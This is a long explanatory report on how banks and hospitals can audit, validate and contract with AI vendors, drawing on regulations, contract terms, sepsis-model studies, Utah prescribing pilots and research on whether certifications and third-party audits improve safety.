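OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) lets a customer audit or inspect the company at most once a year, at the customer's expense, and only to the extent that data protection law requires. The audit must be necessary to confirm that OpenAI handles personal data as promised. Where the law permits, OpenAI can provide a summary of its audit reports instead, so a US bank might never get to inspect OpenAI on site.

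Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) offers customers somewhat better terms. Anthropic provides its SOC 2 report and a summary of its latest penetration test on request. A customer can also audit the relevant controls at its own expense, either itself or through an outside auditor, normally no more than once every 12 months. The two sides must agree on the audit's scope, date and length. The customer also pays Anthropic's reasonable costs, unless data protection law requires the audit or it follows a security breach.

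The customer may use the audit results only to meet its regulatory audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic is complying with the addendum. Banks planning a pooled audit should therefore get Anthropic's written permission to share the findings. Neither company's data terms give a bank the right to examine how well the model reads loan applications, or whether it could help someone build a weapon.

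Microsoft has separate contracts for banks. Its *DORA contract mapping* lists a Financial Services Agreement and a DORA addendum for eligible customers, along with a document that matches the contract terms to the law's requirements. The addendum gives a customer extra rights to end the contract if it objects to a major change involving an important subcontractor. The signed agreements set the details of any site visit, so a bank should read those rather than rely on the mapping.

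Cohere requires a confidentiality agreement before it will share its SOC 2 report, or even its data processing terms. The published terms for its hosted service, dated April 2025, could also hinder testing, because they prohibit customers from accessing the service to monitor its "availability, performance or functionality", or for benchmarking (Cohere, 2025). Read literally, this forbids the monitoring that bank regulators recommend, though Cohere may have meant it to stop competitors. A bank should have the clause removed or changed before it signs.

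Smaller AI companies have also begun to write contracts for European banks. DeepL, a translation company, uses its *DORA Addendum* and two other documents to comply with DORA, with audit rights in its data protection agreement. Cogny, which sells AI for marketing analysis, has a *DORA Addendum* that covers its cloud product but not its self-service one, which it does not offer to financial firms for regulated functions. A legal requirement can evidently lead even small suppliers to offer terms that an American bank would have to negotiate.

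Banks also send vendors long questionnaires, often with nearly the same questions. The industry groups propose a standard set that regulators would recognise. This would save time and let each bank concentrate on questions about its own use of the product, but banks would still be relying on the vendor's account of itself.

### Validating the lending assistant

Suppose our bank decides to treat the assistant as a model. It adds the assistant to its inventory and records the names and versions of the vendor's software and the developer's model. Its validators then collect 2,000 old applications, and experienced loan officers write down the facts a correct summary of each must include.

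The current version makes serious mistakes in 10 of the 2,000 summaries, or one in 200. When the vendor announces an update, the validators run the new version on the same files. The result will vary by chance, so they decide to block the update if 17 or more summaries have serious mistakes. An equally good version would be blocked only about 3% of the time. A version that makes twice as many mistakes would average 20 and be blocked nearly 80% of the time. With only 200 files, the bank would expect one mistake from the old version and two from the worse one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

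The average can also hide a serious fault that affects few applicants. The validators therefore include at least 100 applications with second mortgages, and similar groups of applications with irregular incomes and past bankruptcies. This would have caught the faulty update that lost the bank $40 million in the earlier example.

To test for unfair treatment, the validators copy an application, change only the applicant's name or neighbourhood, and compare the two summaries. Generative models often word the same answer differently each time, so the validators also run the unchanged application several times. If summaries for one neighbourhood are consistently more negative than this variation would explain, the bank has evidence of unfair treatment.

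After launch, staff compare 100 randomly chosen summaries a week with the original documents. The bank handles about 960 applications a week. If 5% of them involve second mortgages, the sample will usually include about five such applications. Staff would therefore very probably notice within a week or two if the assistant began to omit second mortgages. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take 25 hours a week.

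Traditional outcomes analysis is much less useful here. Borrowers may take years to default, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model several times. The bank also never learns whether an applicant it wrongly rejected would have repaid the loan. Checking the summaries against the documents works better, because the correct answer is already in the file.

Conceptual soundness is even harder to check. A validator can examine each variable in the scoring model and its weight, but nobody can explain a language model's summary in the same way, even with access to the language model's weights. SR 26-2 accepts comparison with other models as a practical alternative for some models. Our bank could give the same files to a second assistant and investigate where the two disagree. But if both products use the same underlying model, they may make the same mistake, and the comparison would not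 reveal it.

None of these tests helps if the vendor changes the model without telling the bank. The contract should require notice of updates, time to test them, and the ability to go back to the previous version. A vendor that rents its model from a developer can promise that ability only while the developer keeps the old version available.

Tests on the bank's own files also leave out much of what it might want to know.

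| Question | What the bank can do | What the developer would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant omit important facts? | Test it on applications with known answers | Similar faults that other customers have found |
| What did an update change? | Compare the two versions' answers | What the developer altered, and why |
| Has someone planted a backdoor? | Try phrases that might trigger one | Where the training data came from and who could alter the weights |
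| Could the model help an attacker elsewhere? | Very little | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and records of misuse |

A bank can avoid some of these difficulties by running a model itself, as it could with IBM's Granite or a private installation from Cohere. The model then changes only when the bank installs a new version. But the bank takes on more of the security work and may have to accept a less capable model. It still has to ask the developer about the training data.

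The bank's validators can provide effective challenge to the bank's use of the assistant, as long as the head of lending cannot overrule them. If they find that the model treats self-employed applicants unfairly, they can reject the product or add a manual check, but they cannot make the developer retrain the model. Only someone inside the developer with expertise, independence and authority could do that, and the bank's audit clause does not put such a person there.

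### When many banks use the same model

A bank can validate its assistant carefully and still be exposed to a problem it shares with its competitors. *Third Party Risk Management* describes an industry that depends on a few cloud companies and a few model developers. The industry groups argue that banks cannot credibly threaten to leave these suppliers. That seems truer of cloud companies than of developers, because a vendor can often switch models more easily than a bank can move its records. But after a switch, the bank would have to validate the assistant again, and the new model might be no better.

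The first danger is that the service fails everywhere at once. If reading an application by hand takes an hour, then to do without the assistant our bank needs about 960 extra hours of work a week, or 24 full-time loan officers. It might find that many people for a few days. But if 500 other banks lost the same service, it could not hire temporary staff or move quickly to another vendor, because everyone else would be trying to do the same. The industry groups want regulators to judge banks on their "circuit breakers", meaning their ability to notice a failure, isolate the system and switch to a backup. This is sensible, but each bank's backup also has to work when other banks need theirs at the same time.

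The second danger is that banks using the same model make the same mistakes. Suppose an applicant goes to three banks, each of which gets one summary in 200 seriously wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three get this applicant wrong is one in 8 million. If all three use the same model and it always misreads the same documents, the chance is one in 200. Every bank could then reject an applicant with an unusual payslip, and each rejection would seem to confirm the others. The real chance will fall between these two figures, because banks have different instructions, software and staff.

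A more accurate model does not necessarily solve this. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that when competing firms all adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can be worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each firm used before. A bank that checks only its own error rate would see an improvement and miss the overall decline.

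SR 26-2 has banks consider the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods, but a bank can do this only for its own models. Regulators can look across banks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that some regulators are paying more attention to AI, citing six people familiar with the matter.

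To measure the problem, regulators need to know which models banks use. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and report it to the authorities, who used the registers to choose the 19 critical providers. US examiners could start by collecting the name and version of the underlying model from each bank's inventory. If a developer withdrew a faulty update, examiners would know which banks to contact.

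## What can a hospital inspect and demand?

A hospital can test an AI tool on its own patients, much as a bank can test a lending assistant on old loan files. US privacy law requires the vendor to accept strict terms on patients' data. The government reviews some clinical tools before they go on sale, but many do not go through that review. From December 28, 2026, US vendors will no longer have to tell hospitals how they built and tested the predictive tools in their records software.

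### Which tools the FDA reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which by law include software intended to help diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated January 29, explains the four conditions, all of which software must meet to be exempt. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heartbeat trace. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, who must be able to check the reasons for them instead of relying mainly on the software.

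| Tool | Is it a device? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Marks a suspected tumour on a scan | Yes | It analyses a medical image |
| Warns that a patient may have sepsis and needs urgent care | Yes | The doctor has little time to check the reasons |
| Advises patients directly on treatment | Usually | The user is not a health professional |
| Compares a patient's record with guidelines and shows its sources | Usually not | It can meet all four conditions |
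| Drafts a note from a recorded visit | Usually not | It documents care and recommends nothing |

Whether software counts as a device depends partly on the data it interprets. A blood pressure reading from a check-up is ordinary medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a "pattern", so software that interprets them is a device. CITI Program, a training provider, lists urgent sepsis and stroke alerts among the tools the FDA still treats as devices.

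The FDA loosened its approach in January and will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review. Law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that this was not a fundamental deregulatory shift. That seems right for scans and heart traces. But a doctor shown a single option only has to accept it rather than choose among several, so hospitals should watch how often staff reject these recommendations.

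If a tool has FDA clearance, the hospital can read a public summary of the evidence. Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This often requires no new trial on patients, so the hospital still has to find out how well the tool works with its own scanners and patients.

Our hospital's note-drafting tool would probably get no FDA review. If the vendor later adds a feature that suggests diagnoses, the hospital should ask how that feature meets the four conditions.

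### The facts vendors had to disclose

The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-records software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals used certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

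ONC used this leverage in its HTI-1 rule, which from January 2025 required vendors to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied in certified software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for such tools.

For a sepsis alert, the vendor had to disclose who developed it, who paid for it, which patients it was meant for and when staff should not use it. The vendor also had to describe the training data and state whether the tool used characteristics such as race or age. It had to report on tests of accuracy and fairness, including any on outside data, and on its plans for monitoring and updates. These disclosures amounted to a model card with required headings. HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy, and a vendor could answer that it had no results from outside testing, though a hospital could learn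 something from that answer too.

ONC then proposed to drop the requirement, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*). On October 26, 2026, ONC finalised the new rule, HTI-5. It kept 20 of the 34 certification criteria it had planned to remove, but still ended the 31 disclosures. Vendors also lose their duty under the programme to manage these tools' risks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

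Most people who commented on the disclosures wanted to keep them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC replied that clinicians rarely opened the model cards and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. It expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

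ONC is probably right about clinicians, who won't read 31 facts about an algorithm while treating a deteriorating patient. But some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. ONC's other argument also leaves a gap, because the FDA doesn't review tools that meet its four conditions and the nondiscrimination rule puts the burden on hospitals. They must still make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. HTI-1 made vendors supply that information, but now hospitals have to ask for it.

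Our hospital should save the existing disclosures before December 28. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 facts into purchase contracts and requiring new answers with every model update. A vendor that has already compiled the answers can supply them with little extra work.

### What a HIPAA agreement covers

Under the privacy law HIPAA, a vendor that handles identifiable patient data on a hospital's behalf is a business associate. The hospital must sign a business associate agreement with the vendor before sharing the data. This agreement limits what the vendor may do with the data and requires it to protect the data, report breaches, and, if feasible, return or destroy the data when the contract ends.

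The vendor must get similar promises from its subcontractors. If our note-drafting vendor sends transcripts to a developer's model, it needs its own agreement with that developer. HIPAA requires a vendor to report a breach without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering it. Sixty days is a long time when patients' recordings may be on sale, so a careful buyer would negotiate a deadline of a few days.

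The agreement gives the hospital little power to inspect anything. HIPAA requires the vendor to open its records on the use of patient data to the US health department, but not to the hospital. The government doesn't certify companies as HIPAA-compliant, so hospitals use a SOC 2 report or a HITRUST certificate as evidence of security. The agreement does not cover the accuracy of the vendor's tool.

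OpenAI and Anthropic both launched products for health organisations in January 2026. With ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI offered to sign business associate agreements, provide audit logs and let customers control their encryption keys. It also promised not to train its models on customers' content. With Claude for Healthcare, Anthropic offered HIPAA-ready versions of its products and connections to sources such as Medicare's coverage rules.

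These promises don't cover consumer accounts, so a nurse who pastes a patient's history into a personal chatbot account could put the hospital in breach of the law. OpenAI's consumer product has a confusingly similar name, ChatGPT Health. HIPAA generally doesn't protect records that people upload there themselves, because it applies to health providers, insurers and the companies that work for them.

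Some hospitals will also want zero data retention, which means the vendor does not keep a customer's inputs and outputs. This protects patients, but if a doctor later disputes what the model wrote, the hospital will have to rely on its own copy.

### Guidance from the hospitals' accreditor

The Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredits most US hospitals, has tried to define what a hospital should do for itself. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025). In September the two published guidance with seven elements, listed in Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025): hospitals should put named people in charge of AI, protect privacy, secure data, monitor quality, report safety problems, assess risk and bias, and train staff.

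24x7, a magazine for staff who maintain medical equipment, notes that the guidance also calls for policies on local validation. The people who validate a tool need the power to stop its launch, as in the "effective challenge" that bank regulators look for.

Reporting could be especially useful because hospitals share suppliers. If a note-drafting tool drops the word "not" from one note in 5,000, a single hospital might dismiss the mistake as a fluke, but forty hospitals that pooled their reports would recognise a fault in the product. But the guidance makes reporting voluntary, and hospitals that fear lawsuits may not report mistakes.

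In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals, not vendors, based on the guidance, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). Law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certification does not evaluate individual AI products and that CHAI has published accompanying playbooks, including one on overseeing vendors. Certification therefore shows that a hospital has a process for choosing and monitoring its AI tools, much as ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows that a vendor has a process for managing its AI.

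### How many hospitals test their tools

In a 2025 study, health policy researcher Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their records supplier. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to test.

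ONC's figures for 2024 were considerably higher, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Some of the increase may come from differences in how the two studies counted hospitals. Both studies also rely on hospitals' own reports, so a brief check on 30 patients could count the same as a study of 30,000.

### What local tests have found

Epic's sepsis model shows what a thorough test can reveal. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic developed the model with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when University of Michigan researchers led by Andrew Wong published an independent test in 2021.

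The retrospective study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. The results below are for the alert threshold the researchers chose, which was within Epic's recommended range.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Patient did not | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had already started treating many of the patients it caught. Only 183 of the correct alerts were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one useful alert in every 38.

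The Michigan researchers also measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had told customers to expect between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. Epic objected that they had not tuned the model to the hospital, which it advised customers to do.

In October 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company recommended training the model on each hospital's own patient data before use. It also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Those orders had been a poor clue because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

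Another Michigan study, published in 2024, showed how much this matters. It tested the original model on 77,582 hospital stays. The model scored 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but did only about as well as chance on predictions made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

Even so, the original model could be useful in some settings. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency department patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published in 2022, staff and pharmacists saw the alerts for half the patients. Those patients typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. A hospital therefore has to test the alert along with how its own staff respond to it. None of these studies shows how well Epic's revised model will work in a particular hospital.

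Bias tests need a different comparison, between groups of patients. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that a large teaching hospital used to choose patients for extra care. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients and found that, at the same risk score, the Black patients were sicker. The algorithm predicted future health costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for extra help from about 18% to 47%. An ordinary accuracy test could have missed the disparity because the algorithm predicted costs well.

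Our hospital can borrow from both methods. Suppose its clinicians compare 400 draft notes with the recordings and find serious mistakes in eight, or 2%. The hospital might accept that rate overall, but if five of the eight come from the 40 visits that used an interpreter, the rate for those visits is 12.5%, and the hospital should not use the tool in such visits until the vendor fixes the problem.

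Records from daily use are valuable too. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and raised the total to 84%, which means they approved 58% of the requests the AI had not. This was partly by design, because Medicare requires a clinician to make any refusal and the AI was passing some difficult cases to people. But a hospital that kept similar figures would quickly see whether its staff were correcting a tool or merely agreeing with it.

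### A claim of one error in 100,000

A case in Texas suggests that vendors' own accuracy figures can be unreliable. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which would mean the product almost never invented something dangerous. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the company their patients' data.

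After an investigation, the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. Pieces settled in September 2024 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty. It agreed that for five years it would either explain how it defined and calculated any such figure or have an independent auditor check it. It also had to tell customers about the product's known risks and limits.

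The settlement rested on ordinary consumer protection law, so a state can challenge a false accuracy claim without a special AI law. But it came after hospitals had started using the product, and it did not compensate them. Our hospital should ask its vendor what counts as a severe error, who checked for them and how many notes they read. A vendor that counts more kinds of mistakes as severe may report more severe errors than a competitor, even if its notes are better.

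### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Utah is testing AI that needs less and less supervision. On October 5, 2026, the state began a one-year pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot that loosens oversight in stages. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

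An earlier Utah pilot gives some idea of what such reviews can find. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, and physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal in 720 of 1,000 cases, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the AI would have hurt anyone. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, so the state was right to start an independent review.

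The FDA's position is also unclear. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes an article on whether Doctronic's system should go through the agency's device review. The exemption for clinical advice would be hard to claim once no clinician checks each decision, and a state can waive only its own rules.

Suppose physicians find no serious mistakes in the acne AI's first 100 cases. If its true rate of serious mistakes is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100, which is 5% when *p* is about 3%. So 100 cases without a serious mistake rule out a rate above roughly 3% with 95% confidence. They cannot establish a rate as low as 1%, because an AI with that rate would still have a 37% chance of making no serious mistakes in 100 cases.

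For larger numbers, dividing three by the number of clean cases gives almost the same answer.

| Clean cases | Error rate they rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Above 0.24% |
| 300,000 | Above 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

To support its advertised figure in this way, Pieces would have needed someone to check 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error.

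For acne cream, an error rate of up to 3% may be acceptable, since most mistakes would cause irritation or leave the acne untreated. But the 3% limit assumes that physicians notice every mistake. If they notice only half, finding no mistakes in 100 cases rules out only error rates above 6%.

Rare types of patients are a bigger problem. Suppose the list included a drug that pregnant women must avoid, and one patient in 50 was pregnant. The first 100 patients would include about two pregnant women, with a 13% chance of including none. Even 500 patients would include only about ten, and ten cases without an error wouldn't rule out an error rate of 25% in that group. Nolla could test this much faster by giving the AI 1,000 invented cases of pregnant patients before it is used with real ones.

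If Nolla replaced the model after the 400th patient, the state should restart the count or at least make the company rerun the old cases.

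## Do certificates and audits make suppliers safer?

No published study seems to compare the error rates or security breaches of AI vendors certified to ISO/IEC 42001 with those of uncertified vendors, and the standard has existed only since December 2023. The closest evidence comes from older standards for worker safety and pollution, and from cases in which someone checked the auditors' work. It suggests that such certificates bring modest improvements on average, but that a company can hold one without improving at all. Audits work much better when the supplier doesn't choose the auditor and somebody rechecks the results.

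Certified companies might do better than others because the work of getting certified improves them, or because well-run companies are more likely to apply, which researchers call selection. Either effect can help a bank choose the safer of two vendors. But if a regulator made the certificate compulsory, careless vendors would get it too, and the benefit of selection would disappear.

### Worker safety

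The best evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workers' health and safety that preceded ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires certain procedures but sets no limit on the harm that may occur.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government data on injuries at US workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimated that certified workplaces had 20% fewer injuries than they would have had without the certificate. For example, if injuries fell from 10 a year to 8.75 in the uncertified group, a 20% effect would mean a fall from 10 to 7 in the certified group.

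The sample included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, which published the standard and sells certification. BSI overstates the result by calling it conclusive proof. A company may apply for a certificate in the same year that a new manager starts to take safety seriously, and matching workplaces on past injuries would not account for this. Employers also report their own injuries, and certified employers may have more reason to leave some out.

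*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved after certification, in a sample of 211 listed US manufacturers. The gains were larger in companies with complex operations and closely linked steps. That is mildly encouraging for AI products, which often depend on several companies' software. But these manufacturers also chose whether and when to apply, so certification may not have caused the gains.

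A Spanish study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), gives less reason for optimism. It used a government survey of managers at 5,147 firms, 1,898 of which had the certificate.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant in this simple comparison. Once the researchers adjusted for industry and size, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents, but certification, industry and size together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms.

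The higher death rate doesn't prove that certificates make work more dangerous. Of the 12 industry groups in the survey, only mining and manufacturing showed a significant difference in deaths between certified and other firms, and deaths at work are so rare that a few can change the rate a lot. Certificates were also more common in dangerous industries. About 45% of construction firms had one, compared with 29% of organisations in public administration and education. The study's main weakness is that it covers a single period, so it can't show whether firms became safer after certification.

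The American and Spanish findings on selection are compatible. The careful workplaces apply among similar ones, but dangerous industries apply more often across a whole economy, perhaps because customers and regulators put more pressure on them. A bank should therefore compare a certified lending vendor with other lending vendors, not with software companies in general.

### Pollution and data security

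ISO 14001 is the equivalent standard for environmental management. In 2005, the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than others did. They tried to correct for selection statistically but had to rely on the facilities' self-reported emissions figures.

Other research suggests that results depend on how seriously a company takes the standard. In their review of earlier work, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues describe firms that adopt ISO 14001 and similar standards mainly for their image. These firms' written procedures have little to do with their daily work. An auditor may struggle to tell these firms from the sincere ones because both have the right documents.

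The evidence is weaker for ISO 27001, the information security standard that many AI vendors are certified to. Researchers have mostly studied its effect on profits. A 2016 study by Carol Hsu and two colleagues found no significant effect on companies' financial performance. Breaches would be a better measure, but companies don't discover or report all of them, and a certified company with good monitoring may discover more. HITRUST, which runs a separate certification program, reported that 99.41% of the systems it had certified had no reported breach in 2024, but this doesn't show how many would have had a breach without the certificate.

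### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors were honest, in a randomised trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. None of the studies above tested this.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The formal safeguards were strong. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as AI vendors do when they seek a certificate.

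Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one would cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. About half carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

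- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors' reports with independent measurements.

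| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings in the same range when colleges rechecked | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported illegal levels of soot and dust at 7% of plants, while the colleges found them at 59%. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

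The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance.

The trial's main weakness is that the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that pay mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. About 30% of plants in each group also filed no report in the first year. AI auditors have no agreed way to measure most of what worries their customers, whereas the auditors in Gujarat measured pollution with standard equipment.

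Even so, this is the strongest evidence that how auditors get their work affects what they report. Gujarat's safeguards resembled those that certification bodies rely on today, including qualified staff, accreditation and the threat of losing it, but auditors still reported false results in nearly three of every ten readings.

### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

New York City has tried compulsory audits of AI. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates have had to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but the city law doesn't set a minimum or stop employers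 from using a tool with a low ratio.

In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit report, because the students couldn't see which employers used a covered tool. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, since a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

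Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on such audits or knew the field well. They concluded that the law had not created an effective audit system, partly because it did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. The sample is small, and auditors may prefer rules that create more work for them, but the employers' websites support their account.

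Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

None of this shows whether an audited tool treats applicants more fairly. Researchers would need to compare the tools' results before and after an audit, and the law doesn't require employers to publish enough data for that. Our bank faces a similar choice about its lending assistant. If it lets the vendor decide which updates are important enough to test, the vendor may choose very few.

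### Breast implants with a valid certificate

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to roughly 300,000 women worldwide. European law required a private certifier to approve the company's quality system, and PIP used the German firm TÜV Rheinland from 1997. PIP then filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. A British government review later found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands.

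TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times, with advance notice. It examined the quality system but not the implants or the business records that would have shown what silicone PIP was buying. Staff hid the evidence before auditors arrived. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

A court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013, but the responsibility of its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was harder to settle. In 2017, the European Court of Justice held that certifiers had been under no general duty to test devices, search records or make unannounced visits, though they did have to act on signs that a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The company maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

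The EU has since required certifiers to visit device makers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. These checks directly address what went wrong at PIP. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has no comparable duty to run the product, so a vendor could show the auditor good test records for one model and sell customers another.

### The Delve allegations

Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 reports, ISO certificates and HIPAA compliance. Investors had valued it at $300 million. In March 2026, an anonymous former customer publicly accused Delve of large-scale fraud, which the company denies.

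DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company gave customers ready-made evidence of events that never happened, such as board meetings, and drafted the auditors' conclusions, which the audit firms then signed without checking. DeepDelver's employer was offered a SOC 2 package for $15,000 and bargained it down to $6,000, with an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. As with the cheap audits in Gujarat, a customer should ask what work such a low price pays for, though the price alone doesn't prove fraud.

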